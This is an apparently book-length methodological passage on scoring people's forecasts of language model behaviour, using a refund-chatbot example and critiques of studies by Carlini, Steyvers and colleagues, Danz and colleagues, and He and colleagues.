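When the last forecast is in, the researcher should run the target again on the same items and count how many answers flipped. Some would flip even if nothing had changed, so she needs two runs at the start and two at the end. Suppose the chance of approval on a request was $p$ at the start and is $q$ at the end. A run from the start and a run from the end then disagree with probability $p(1-q)+q(1-p)$. Two runs from the start disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, and two from the end with probability $2q(1-q)$. Subtracting the average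 of these last two from the first leaves

$$p(1-q)+q(1-p)-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[2p(1-p)+2q(1-q)\right]=(p-q)^2$$

The average excess disagreement across all items therefore measures how much the probabilities of approval have changed. For questions with more than two possible answers, the same subtraction gives half the sum of the squared changes in the answers' probabilities.

In Chen and colleagues' data, GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its poll answers between March and June, while two runs of the same version disagreed on 2.8% of answers for March and 7.0% for June. Those two rates average 4.9%, so about 22 of the 27 percentage points reflect the change of version.

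The refund shop's chatbot always made the same decision on 900 requests, and on another 100 it made its more common decision 70% of the time. If the chatbot didn't change, two runs would differ on average on 42 of the 1,000 requests, or 4.2%. If the runs at the start and end of the study differ on 12%, the chatbot has almost certainly changed.

### What a 12% flip rate does to the score

If a share $f$ of the decisions flips, and flips are equally likely whether or not the forecast was right, an accuracy of $a$ becomes

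$$a' = a(1-f) + (1-a)f$$

With $f$ = 12%, the forecasters' accuracy falls from 89.5% to 80.0%, and the accuracy of always predicting approval falls from 80% to 72.8%. The forecasters' lead shrinks from 9.5 points to 7.2, even though they are no worse at reading refund requests.

Without the assumption of independence, we can infer much less from the flip rate alone. If all 120 flips fall on requests the forecasters had predicted correctly, their accuracy drops to 77.5%. If the flips correct all 105 of their mistakes and the other 15 make correct predictions wrong, it rises to 98.5%. Real changes will usually fall in between. Suppose 60 of the flips are among the routine requests and 60 among the odd ones, and are independent of the forecasts within each group. The forecasters then lose a net 54 correct predictions on the routine requests and gain a net 12 on the odd ones, which leaves their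 accuracy at 85.3%.

The researcher has the forecasts and both sets of decisions, so she can score the forecasts against each set and publish both scores with the flip rate. The opening score shows how well the forecasts fit the chatbot she asked about, and the closing score shows how well they fit the chatbot that customers now have.

### Which claims expire

An accuracy level applies only to the version of the model that was studied, as Carlini's warning about GPT-4 at launch implies. A lead over a simple rule can also disappear when the model changes, as the refund example shows. The claim that people expect too much of a model can stop being true as well, because a better model may meet their expectations.

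He and colleagues accept that newer models may come closer to what people expect, but think the habit they found of people projecting their own choices onto the chatbot may last. They estimate this habit by comparing each participant's prediction with that participant's own choice. The calculation doesn't use GPT-4o's answers, so replacing those answers with another model's would not change the estimate. But the accuracy of the predictions already depended on the model in 2025. When He and colleagues scored the same predictions against three other models, people came closer to the smaller models' choices than to the larger ones'.

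This makes the projection finding independent of GPT-4o's answers, but it doesn't show that the habit will last. The participants formed their ideas about chatbots from the products of early 2025, and people who have delegated decisions to an AI agent for years may predict differently. To support a claim that the habit will last, researchers would have to repeat the experiment later with new participants, preferably with several target models and some forecasters who know those models well. They should keep the problems and wording the same, or they won't know whether a different result comes from the people or the questions.

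They would also have to check whether it is still a mistake for people to predict that the model will choose what they would choose themselves. A chatbot with access to a user's past decisions may choose as that user would, in which case a user who predicts their own choice will often be right.

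## Scoring probability forecasts

The refund shop's forecasters have so far answered only "approve" or "refuse". A new clerk instead gives each of the 1,000 requests a probability of approval: 95% for 600, 80% for 200 and 40% for the other 200. The chatbot then approves 540 of those she put at 95%, 160 of those at 80% and 100 of those at 40%.

A researcher could turn her probabilities into yes/no predictions by counting every one above 50% as "approve". Her predictions would then be right for 540 + 160 + 100 = 800 requests, or 80%, the same as predicting approval every time. But her probabilities are still useful, because the chatbot approved nine in ten of the requests she was surest about and only half of those she doubted. A manager who checked the 200 doubtful requests by hand would catch half of the refusals while reading a fifth of the requests.

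Yes/no accuracy ignores how confident a forecaster was, because it treats 51% and 99% as the same prediction. Confidence ratings from 1 to 5, like those in Hong and Roth's study, don't solve the problem, since nobody knows what probability a volunteer meant by a 4. It is better to ask for a probability between 0% and 100%.

### Rules that reward honesty

The researcher then needs a rule that turns each probability into a score. Scoring by the distance between the stated probability and the outcome encourages exaggeration. If the clerk believes that a request has a 70% chance of approval and says so, her expected distance is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, but she can lower it to 0.30 by claiming to be certain of approval.

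Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters can't improve their expected score by reporting a probability other than the one they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Yes/no accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, because a forecaster who believes 70% has the same expected score whether she reports 51%, 70% or 99%.

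The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is strictly proper. Its expected value, as given earlier, is $(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$, where $p$ now stands for the probability the forecaster believes and $q$ for the one she states. Only the first term depends on $q$, and it is zero only when $q=p$, so stating any other probability makes her expected score worse.

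Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Gneiting credits it to the statistician I. J. Good, who proposed it in 1952. Its expected value is $-p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q)$, and the slope of this expression with respect to $q$ is

$$\frac{q-p}{q(1-q)}$$

The slope is negative when $q$ is below $p$ and positive when $q$ is above $p$, so the lowest point is again at $q=p$. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy gave a general description of all such rules in 1956, and by the 1970s researchers in meteorology, economics and psychology were using them to assess forecasts.

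The two rules differ in how they treat errors, as the case $p$ = 0.7 shows.

| Stated probability | Expected distance | Expected Brier score | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.765 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

If the true probability of an outcome is 0.7, forecasts of 0.9 and 0.5 have the same expected Brier score, because both are off by 0.2. Under log loss, 0.9 has a worse expected score than 0.5, which is the forecast of someone who knows nothing about the outcome. A single wrong forecast made with complete certainty makes a forecaster's average log loss infinite.

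Log loss is more useful than the Brier score for rare outcomes. If a chatbot insults one customer in a hundred and a forecaster puts the chance at one in a thousand, her expected Brier score is 0.00998, less than 1% above the best possible 0.0099. Her expected log loss is 0.070, which is 25% above the best possible 0.056. A hospital that wants to know whether its staff can foresee rare dangerous answers should therefore not rely on the Brier score alone. But when forecasters tend to type 0% or 100%, a few rash entries can dominate the log loss. A study can report both scores if the researchers preregister which one is the main result.

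The rule that Vafa and colleagues used to compare beliefs with eight models is not proper, because its expected score is linear in the belief, like the distance in the table. For a user who needs to be 50% sure, a belief of 0.7 about a question with a true chance of 0.7 scores 0.58 on average, while a belief of 1 scores 0.70. BERT supplied the beliefs, so no forecaster could exploit this. But the rule still rewards extreme beliefs as well as accurate ones, which is another reason to treat the small differences between those models with caution.

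### Splitting the Brier score into parts

A single average doesn't tell the clerk what to improve. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into three parts. Group the forecasts by the probability stated, and let $n_k$ be the number of forecasts in group $k$, $q_k$ the stated probability, $o_k$ the share of those items on which the outcome occurred, $\bar{o}$ the base rate and $N$ the total number of forecasts. Then

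$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(q_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(o_k-\bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution measures how far the observed frequencies in the forecaster's groups are from the base rate, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, which the forecaster can't influence.

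| Clerk's stated probability | Requests | Share approved | Added to reliability | Added to resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 0.90 | 0.0015 | 0.006 |
| 0.80 | 200 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 200 | 0.50 | 0.0020 | 0.018 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.0035 | 0.024 |

With a base rate of 80%, uncertainty is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the clerk's Brier score is 0.0035 − 0.024 + 0.16 = 0.1395. Forecasting 80% for every request would score 0.16, so the clerk did better, although her yes/no accuracy was no better than always predicting approval. Most of her advantage came from the 200 requests she doubted. She was slightly too extreme at both ends, but correcting this would only lower her score to 0.136. To improve much further, she would have to get better at distinguishing requests that are approved from those that aren't.

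If the chatbot's decisions vary on only 100 of the requests, and split 70 to 30 on each of those as in the earlier example, a forecaster who knew every probability exactly would have an expected Brier score of 0.021.

Brier scores from studies with different base rates aren't directly comparable, because uncertainty is part of the score. If a model answers 95% of questions correctly, a forecaster who always predicts 95% scores 0.0475, about a third of the clerk's score, without knowing anything about individual questions. Skill scores correct for this by measuring improvement over a simple rule.

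Murphy's formula is exact only if every forecast in a group is the same number. Researchers usually put forecasts such as 83%, 85% and 88% into one bin, and the three parts then no longer add up exactly to the Brier score. Researchers should calculate the score from the original forecasts and use the bins only for the three parts.

### Calibration error and the area under the curve

Many papers on language models report calibration and discrimination separately, without a Brier score. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the forecasts into bins, take the absolute difference between the average forecast and the observed frequency in each bin, and average these differences, weighting each bin by its share of the forecasts. The clerk's ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.05.

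The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC (area under the curve). Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen approved request got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen refused one, with a tie counting as half. The clerk's AUC is 0.725.

| Forecaster | ECE | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 0.05 | 0.725 | 0.140 |
| Clerk, corrected to 90%, 80% and 50% | 0 | 0.725 | 0.136 |
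| Anyone who always says 80% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.160 |
| Clerk, with every number halved | 0.395 | 0.725 | 0.294 |

A forecaster who always predicts the base rate is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't distinguish one request from another. The blogger dynomight (2023) illustrates this in *Are language models good at making predictions?* with two people predicting coin flips. One always gives heads a 50% chance, while the other always says 0% or 100% and is always right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second person's forecasts distinguish the flips that land heads from those that land tails.

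AUC has the opposite weakness because it depends only on the order of the forecasts. Halving all the clerk's probabilities wouldn't change the AUC, but a manager who believed the halved probabilities would expect the chatbot to refuse most of the requests it approves. With probabilities like these, a forecaster can rank requests well and still get a much worse Brier score than someone who always says 50%.

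Calibration also takes a lot of data to measure. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives ten events a 70% chance, the share that happen will differ from 70% by 11 percentage points on average, by chance. ECE counts those differences as errors, so small samples make forecasters look worse calibrated than they are. dynomight had GPT-4 forecast 5,000 questions from an online prediction market and sorted the forecasts by 16 subjects and 20 probability bins. That left about 16 forecasts per bin in each subject, and the calibration curves were noisy. The pattern was clearer with all subjects combined. Events that GPT-4 had given an 80% chance happened between 60% and 75% of the time.

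Mishandling ties can also distort AUC, and ties are common because people favor round numbers. The clerk used only three values, so nearly a third of the pairs of one approved and one refused request are ties. If a researcher gave no credit for ties, the clerk's AUC would fall from 0.725 to 0.57, and she would appear to predict little better than chance.

### Carlini's game, scored again

Carlini's forecasting game uses log loss, and its final results page lists other players' average loss on each of 28 questions. These averages add up to 39.241 in one saved copy of the page and 39.141 in another, a mean of 1.40 in both. The small difference suggests that the pool of players changed between the two copies.

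The players' average loss was twice the 0.693 they would have had by leaving every forecast at the default of 50%. Only two questions, the capital of France (about 0.12) and an integration-by-parts problem (about 0.56), have an average loss below 0.693 in either copy. A question labeled "ASCII hello" has the highest average loss, 2.39.

Much of the average may come from how the game scores certainty, so it may not mean that people's ideas about GPT-4 were worse than useless.

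In the saved copies, no individual loss is above 6.908 or below 0.001. These are the losses for giving the actual outcome a probability of 0.1% and 99.9%, so the site apparently changes an entry of 0 to 0.001 and an entry of 1 to 0.999. Without such a limit, one player who was certain and wrong would make the average infinite. With it, each such mistake still adds about as much to the total loss as ten answers of 50%. For the question about the capital of France, an average loss of 0.118 could mean either that everyone gave GPT-4 an 89% chance of answering correctly, or that 98.3% of players were sure it would and 1.7% misread the scale or entered 0 as a joke.

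Players who entered only 0 or 1 and were right on 80% of the questions would have an average log loss of 0.2 × 6.908 + 0.8 × 0.001 = 1.38, almost exactly the game's average. Their Brier score would be 0.20, which beats the 0.25 for always saying 50%. If the site had limited forecasts to between 5% and 95%, their log loss would be 0.64, which also beats always saying 50%. The real players were certainly more varied, but whether the same forecasts beat always saying 50% could still depend on the scoring rule and the limit.

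The choice of questions probably raised the losses as well. Carlini's results page invites readers to send in questions that reveal "surprising capabilities or weaknesses in GPT-4", and he decides which ones to add. If a player says 80% for a kind of question that GPT-4 gets right 80% of the time, her expected log loss on a random sample of such questions is 0.50. If someone instead picks surprising examples, so that GPT-4 gets only half of them right, her loss rises to 0.92, although she knows as much about GPT-4 as before. Always saying 50% gives a loss of 0.693 on either set, which is worse than her score on the random sample but better than her score on the surprising examples.

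The page also labeled both players whose results survive as overconfident, meaning their probabilities were too close to 0 or 1, whichever way they leaned. Someone who gives GPT-4 a 5% chance on a puzzle it solves is overconfident in this sense but underrates the model. The table of losses omits the average forecast for each question and whether GPT-4 got it right, so we can't use it to determine whether players expected too much or too little of GPT-4, or to calculate accuracy, a Brier score or a base rate.

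Carlini also doesn't report how many players took part, how many times he ran each question, or which dated snapshot of GPT-4 he used, only that it was the model at launch. The players weren't a sample of any defined group. Students in at least one university class played the game as an exercise, with instructions on their SIUE course page to estimate how likely "ChatGPT" was to answer correctly. In 2023, that name could also have meant a weaker model than GPT-4.

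On these 28 questions, the players' probabilities were on average so extreme that answering 50% every time would have given them a better log loss. The table also shows which questions hurt the players' scores most, which could help someone choose topics for a properly sampled study. But the launch version of GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these topics would need to be tested again and can't be assumed to be blind spots.

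### What people think a model knows

Carlini's players forecast an answer they couldn't see. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed participants a question with a model's answer and explanation, and asked for the probability that the answer was correct. Because participants judged one finished answer, it didn't matter whether the model would answer differently on another run, so in principle a participant could be right every time.

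In the first experiment, 41 people judged multiple-choice answers from GPT-3.5, 39 judged multiple-choice answers from PaLM 2, and 42 judged short answers to trivia questions from a third model. The paper calls this model GPT-4o but gives its API name as gpt-4o-mini, which is a smaller and cheaper model. A second experiment with 179 other participants varied the wording of the explanations. The researchers recruited all 301 participants through Prolific. All were native English speakers in the United States, and each judged 40 questions. The paper identifies the PaLM 2 version as text-bison@002 and the GPT-3.5 version as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, but it gives no dated snapshots.

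The researchers chose questions based on the model's confidence in its answers. For the multiple-choice questions from MMLU, confidence was the probability the model assigned to the letter it chose. For the trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true". They picked about equal numbers of questions from four bands of confidence, as far as the supply of low-confidence questions allowed. This produced 350 multiple-choice questions for each of the two older models and 336 trivia questions.

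Selecting this way ensures that participants see plenty of answers the model was unsure about, and it also lowers the base rate of correct answers. The trivia model was right on 85% of the 5,000 questions it was tried on, but only 63% of the 336 that participants judged. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 63% to 55%, and PaLM 2's from 51% to 50%.

Steyvers and colleagues compared people's stated probabilities with the model's own confidence, using ECE and AUC. They call the difference in ECE the calibration gap and the difference in AUC the discrimination gap.

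| Target model | ECE, model | ECE, people | AUC, model | AUC, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o (gpt-4o-mini) | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

People's calibration was much worse than the model's for the two older models, mainly because people expected too many answers to be correct. The selection of questions explains part of this for GPT-3.5 but hardly any of it for PaLM 2, whose accuracy was nearly the same on the sample and the full set. The PaLM 2 result is therefore the study's best evidence that people overestimated a model, at least on difficult exam questions.

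The trivia result is much weaker. The calibration gap is only 0.024, and the sampling could account for much of people's error. Someone who gave every trivia answer an 85% chance of being right would have matched the model's accuracy on the full 5,000 questions, but would look overconfident by 22 points on the 336 selected ones. Gigerenzer and colleagues found the same problem in general-knowledge quizzes. The researchers who selected the 336 questions know how many questions each confidence band contained, so they could have weighted the answers to match the full pool, but they report people's results only for the selected questions.

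The discrimination gap is more consistent, between 0.14 and 0.19 for all three models, and a low base rate doesn't by itself lower AUC. People who read the standard explanations could tell right answers from wrong ones only a little better than chance. However, the AUC formula printed in the paper gives no credit for ties. If the researchers' code followed it literally, the reported gap is too large, because the formula would lower the AUC of people, who often repeat round numbers, but barely affect that of a model, whose internal probabilities almost never tie. The paper describes 0.5 as chance level, which suggests that they used the ordinary version. Their data and code are public, so anyone could check which version they used and calculate the missing Brier scores.

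The calibration figures for people also come from pooled answers, because 40 questions are too few to calculate a reliable ECE for each person. The pooled ECE may not match any individual's calibration. For example, if one participant says 90% and another says 50% about answers that are right 70% of the time, their errors can cancel, but only if both forecasts fall into the same bin.

In the second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", each in three lengths. People gave lower probabilities when the wording was less certain. They also gave higher probabilities to longer explanations, although length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement of certainty.

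The researchers then kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's confidence. Among these, people's ECE for GPT-3.5 fell from 0.264 to 0.150 and their AUC rose from 0.589 to 0.694. But the researchers had picked the cutoffs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" to give good results on the same data. Averaged over all the cutoffs they tried, ECE was 0.203 and AUC was 0.649, a smaller improvement but probably a fairer estimate. No participant used a chatbot that always matched its wording to its confidence.

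People who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly were not clearly better at judging GPT-3.5's answers on it (AUC 0.600 against 0.579). Researchers who want expert forecasters should therefore test their expertise instead of relying on self-ratings.

### Paying for probabilities

Participants in these experiments received $8 or $5 regardless of the probabilities they gave. A flat fee gives people no reason to misreport their beliefs, but also little reason to think hard, especially about later questions. Researchers can tie payment to a proper scoring rule to encourage both effort and honesty. Log loss is hard to convert into payments because its penalty has no upper limit. The Brier score never exceeds 1, so a researcher could pay $8 multiplied by one minus the score.

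Someone who believes there is an 80% chance that the chatbot will approve, and reports 80%, would receive $7.68 if it approves and $2.88 if it refuses, or $6.72 on average. If she reported 50%, she would receive $6 either way. A person who dislikes risk may well prefer the certain $6, so her report would reflect her attitude to risk as well as her belief.

Economists designed the binarized scoring rule to keep forecasters' attitudes to risk from distorting their reports. It pays in chances of winning a fixed prize. The forecaster wins $8 with a probability of one minus her Brier score. Whether she is cautious or reckless, she prefers a higher chance of winning, and on average she gets the highest chance by reporting what she believes.

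In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested whether people behave as this argument predicts. They told students the chance that the computer had picked a red urn over a blue one, for example 8 in 10, and then asked how likely it was that the urn was red, so the correct report was the number the students had just read. About 60 students in each group did this for ten rounds. They told every group that accurate reports would give them the best chance of winning. One group also saw the exact chances of winning for every report they considered, and another did not.

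In the group that saw the figures, 41.5% of reports were wrong, compared with 21.7% in the group that didn't. When the true probability wasn't 50%, the shares were 52.8% and 20.3%. Wrong reports in the group that saw the figures tended to err toward 50%.

The payoffs make this understandable. When the true chance of red is 80%, someone who reports this honestly wins the prize 96% of the time if the urn is red and 36% of the time if it is blue. Reporting 70% instead changes these to 91% and 51%. Because red is four times as likely as blue, this lowers the overall chance of winning, but only from 84% to 83%. Someone who forgets that red is more likely sees a loss of 5 points for a gain of 15, which looks like a good trade. Some students wrote afterwards that they had stayed at 50% because it guaranteed them a 75% chance of the prize.

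A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning reduced the share of wrong reports to 32.5%, still well above the share without any figures. Another group started without figures but learned after each round what chance of winning their reports had given them. Their share of wrong reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* (Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, 2025) confirmed the pull toward the center by reanalyzing the original data, without running the experiment again. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), a review of such tests, concludes that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful reports. The urn experiment differs from forecasting language model outputs because the students knew the exact probability,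 while someone predicting a chatbot has only a vague idea of it. A vague belief may be easier or harder to distort.

If the effect carries over, it could create false findings about how people see AI. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and people believe this, but the payment table leads them to say 80%. The researcher will report that people underrate the model by ten percentage points. Danz and colleagues produced this kind of error when they repeated a well-known study of gender and competition. Without the payoff figures, men were more overconfident than women, as in the original study, but the difference disappeared when the figures were included.

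Researchers should tell participants, truthfully, that reporting what they believe gives them the best chance of winning, and offer to show the exact formula at the end to anyone who asks. In the group that saw no figures, one student in 60 asked. Researchers should withhold scores on individual items until the session is over, which also keeps forecasters from learning during the task. They can add a few items with known probabilities, such as a draw from an urn, to measure how strongly these participants lean toward 50%. Rewarding participants for guessing an average correctly requires a different scoring rule.

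She should also avoid giving the whole prize to the best forecaster. When only first place counts, a forecaster who honestly says 80% will usually lose to someone who said 100% and was lucky, so everyone has a reason to exaggerate. A ranking without prize money creates the same incentive. Carlini's results page compares each player with all the others, so some of the players who typed 0 or 1 may have been trying to finish near the top.

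## Scoring forecasts of averages, amounts and traits

Suppose the refund shop lets its chatbot offer vouchers to unhappy customers. A clerk reads one complaint and thinks there is a 60% chance that the chatbot will offer $10 and a 40% chance that it will offer $50. If a researcher asks her for a single amount, she could reasonably say $10, the most likely offer, or $26, the average. The scoring rule determines which answer has the better expected score.

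### The report that each rule rewards

Squared error rewards the mean. If $Y$ is the amount of the voucher and $\mu$ is its mean under the clerk's belief, a report of $q$ has an expected squared error of

$$E[(q-Y)^2]=(q-\mu)^2+\text{Var}(Y)$$

Only the first term depends on her report, and it is zero when she reports $\mu$, which is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 50 = 26.

Under absolute error, the distance between report and outcome, a forecaster minimizes her expected error by reporting her median. Raising her report by a dollar increases her error by a dollar if the voucher turns out smaller and reduces it by a dollar if it turns out larger. She should raise it only while a larger voucher is more likely, so if she puts a 60% chance on $10, she should never report more than $10.

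Researchers can also pay a fixed sum for any forecast close enough to the actual value. Forecasters then do best by reporting the number most likely to be close enough. The table assumes payment for forecasts within 10% of the actual voucher amount.

| Clerk's report | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error | Chance of payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 640 | 16 | 60% |
| $26 | 384 | 19.2 | 0% |
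| $50 | 960 | 24 | 40% |

Under the window rule, her expected pay is highest if she reports $10, although her mean is $26. If a hundred clerks share her belief and vouchers for such complaints do average $26, the researcher will find an average report of $10 and conclude that the clerks underestimate the chatbot's average voucher by $16, when they had it exactly right. Her median is also $10, but the median and the best-paid report can differ. If she put 40% on $10, 30% on $30 and 30% on $50, her median would be $30, but the best-paid report would still be about $10.

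A percentage window also favors large numbers, because 10% of a large amount is more than 10% of a small one. If the clerk thought every amount from $0 to $100 equally likely, a report of $50 would have a 10% chance of payment and a report of $90 an 18% chance. She would do better to report $90 than $50, even though $50 is both the mean and the median.

Researchers like windows, which count a forecast as correct if it falls close enough to the actual value, because they are easy to explain. They work well when researchers want the value each person considers most likely. To elicit the mean, researchers should use squared error, perhaps converted into a chance of winning a prize. They should also tell forecasters that an average can be an amount the chatbot never offers, since many people will otherwise give the typical amount.

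### Ten economic problems

He and colleagues used a percentage window in their January 2025 experiment on GPT-4o. The 300 participants, US residents recruited through Prolific, first made their own choices in nine economic problems with real money at stake. They then predicted the average choice of "an AI chatbot" acting for a user in those nine problems and one more. Eight of the ten problems came from a 2021 study by Snowberg and Yariv, and He and colleagues added the other two. All ten are standard laboratory problems, so they don't represent the decisions that people hand to chatbots.

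Two of the problems are bets. In one, participants can stake any part of 100 tokens on a 35% chance of tripling the stake. In the other, they can stake any part of 200 tokens on a 50% chance of getting back 2.5 times the stake. In a third problem, participants say how many tokens in 60 days would be as good as 150 tokens in 30 days, on a scale from 150 to 400. Five are dictator games, in which a person decides how many tokens to give to a stranger who has no say. In one of these, the stranger receives double what the person gives, and in another the stranger receives half. The last two are the prisoner's dilemma and a beauty contest, where everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and the person whose number is closest to two-thirds of the average wins.

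The preregistration, *Beliefs about Generative Artificial Intelligence in Economic Decisions*, is dated 30 January 2025. It fixed the sample size, the target model (GPT-4o), the accuracy measure and the test for projection before any data existed.

He and colleagues told GPT-4o to reply with only a number, so its choice was the first token. They took the 20 most likely first tokens, which accounted for 99.6% of the probability on average, and weighted each number by its probability. For the prisoner's dilemma, they recorded the probability of the cooperative option. Averaging these results over the 100 queries per problem gives a precise figure for a model that answers immediately, though GPT-4o might have chosen differently if it had been allowed to reason first.

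Participants earned 100 tokens, worth ten cents, for each prediction within 10% of GPT-4o's average. Taken literally, this rule rewarded only predictions of 11 or 12 on the first bet, but anything from 129 to 156 in the 300-token dictator game. The table gives the averages, and its last three columns show He and colleagues' accuracy measure, its value for someone who always picks the middle of the scale (calculated here from the published averages), and the effect of participants' own choices on their predictions.

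| Problem | People chose | People predicted | GPT-4o chose | Accuracy measure | Measure for the middle | Effect of own choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet from 100 | 31.99 | 36.48 | 11.77 | 0.154 | 0.32 | 0.368 |
| Bet from 200 | 91.80 | 96.84 | 123.10 | 0.161 | 0.26 | 0.442 |
| Price of waiting | 300.48 | 282.26 | 174.85 | 0.145 | 0.20 | 0.459 |
| Give from 100 | 27.27 | 31.68 | 48.94 | 0.204 | 0.96 | 0.347 |
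| Give from 300 | 80.36 | 90.38 | 142.61 | 0.161 | 0.90 | 0.435 |
| Give from 100, doubled | 28.92 | 32.61 | 64.02 | 0.105 | 0.60 | 0.493 |
| Give from 100, halved | 27.89 | 29.70 | 38.59 | 0.170 | 0.66 | 0.383 |
| Cooperate (%) | 57.33 | 51.17 | 10.08 | 0.130 | 0.16 | 0.149 |
| Beauty contest | 50.65 | 48.57 | 24.13 | 0.078 | 0.02 | 0.401 |
| Give from 200 | not asked | 62.32 | 95.76 | | | |

In all nine problems that people also answered for themselves, the average prediction is much closer to people's own choices than to GPT-4o's, a pattern He and colleagues call anthropomorphic projection.

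The payment rule makes the average report slightly harder to interpret, because it needn't equal the average belief. A participant who thought GPT-4o's average would probably be near zero, but might be near 50, did best to report a number near zero. With ten cents at stake, most people may have just typed their best guess, but we can't tell from the data whether they did.

### A measure that never goes below zero

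He and colleagues call their measure relative prediction accuracy. Let $\bar{X}$ be people's average choice, $\bar{P}$ their average prediction and $\bar{Y}$ GPT-4o's average choice. Their formula is equivalent to

$$\text{RPA}=\frac{|\bar{P}-\bar{X}|}{|\bar{P}-\bar{X}|+|\bar{P}-\bar{Y}|}$$

For the 100-token dictator game, the average prediction is 4.41 tokens from people's choice and 17.26 from GPT-4o's, so the measure is 4.41/(4.41 + 17.26) = 0.204. A value of 1 means that the average prediction matches GPT-4o's choice, and 0 means that it matches people's.

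The measure is supposed to estimate a parameter $r$ in He and colleagues' model, in which the average prediction starts at the human average and goes a fraction $r$ of the way to the model's choice:

$$\bar{P}=\bar{X}+r(\bar{Y}-\bar{X}),\qquad r=\frac{\bar{P}-\bar{X}}{\bar{Y}-\bar{X}}$$

When the prediction lies between the two averages, $r$ and the measure are equal. On the 100-token bet, the prediction and GPT-4o's average fell on opposite sides of the human average. People staked 32 tokens and expected GPT-4o to stake 36, but it staked only 12, so $r$ is 4.49/(−20.22) = −0.22. The measure discards the signs and gives 0.154, which suggests that people's prediction moved 15% of the way from their own average toward GPT-4o's, when it actually moved away from it. The model allows only values of $r$ from 0 to 1, so it can't produce this negative value. The 4.49-token difference is unlikely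 to be due to chance, since the published spreads and correlation imply a standard error of about 1.6 tokens.

The measure can also improve as predictions get worse. If everyone had predicted that GPT-4o would stake all 100 tokens, the error would have been 88 tokens instead of 25, but the measure would have been 0.44, nearly three times its actual value. The measure approaches 0.5 as the prediction moves further from the true amount in either direction.

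The measure also becomes meaningless when people and the model choose alike, because both distances are then nearly equal whatever people predict. The preregistration therefore drops any problem where the two averages differ by less than a tenth of the standard deviation of people's choices. None of the GPT-4o results were that close. But in an appendix that scores the same predictions against other models, He and colleagues keep two cases that this rule would have removed, and their scores can't be used to judge the forecasters. In the dictator game with halved gifts, GPT-4o-mini gave 27.93 tokens and people gave 27.89, giving a measure of 0.506. On the first bet, Gemini-1.5-Flash staked 31.59 and people staked 31.99, giving a measure of 0.479.

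Reporting $r$ with its sign, next to the plain error in tokens, would avoid most of these problems.

### Always answering 50

A participant with no idea what GPT-4o does might pick 50 every time. This would give a measure of 0.65/26.52 = 0.02 in the beauty contest, 7.33/47.25 = 0.16 in the prisoner's dilemma, and 22.73/23.79 = 0.96 in the 100-token dictator game. The participant knows equally little in each case, but the values differ because the middle of the scale happens to be near people's choices in the first two problems and near GPT-4o's in the third.

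This weakens the findings on the beauty contest and the prisoner's dilemma. The average predictions were 48.57 and 51.17, about what 300 people guessing blindly would average, so the low values aren't evidence that people expected GPT-4o to behave like a person. The same problem affects the 200-token bet and the price of waiting to a lesser degree, because predictions there were also close to the middle.

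The dictator game results are much more convincing. GPT-4o gave away nearly half of its tokens in the 100-token and 300-token games, so participants would have been almost exactly right if they had guessed near the middle of the scale. Instead, they predicted that it would give away about 30%, close to what people themselves gave. This is good evidence that they expected GPT-4o to be about as selfish as people.

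The middle of the scale may also explain the odd result on the first bet. In eight of the nine problems, the average prediction lies between the average of people's own choices and the middle of the scale, and in the ninth it falls outside that range by less than two points. Participants could have produced this pattern without knowing anything about GPT-4o, by starting from their own choice and hedging toward the middle. Any shift toward GPT-4o's choice would then be a coincidence. On the first bet, the middle and GPT-4o's choice lie on opposite sides of the human average, so hedging would move predictions away from GPT-4o's choice.

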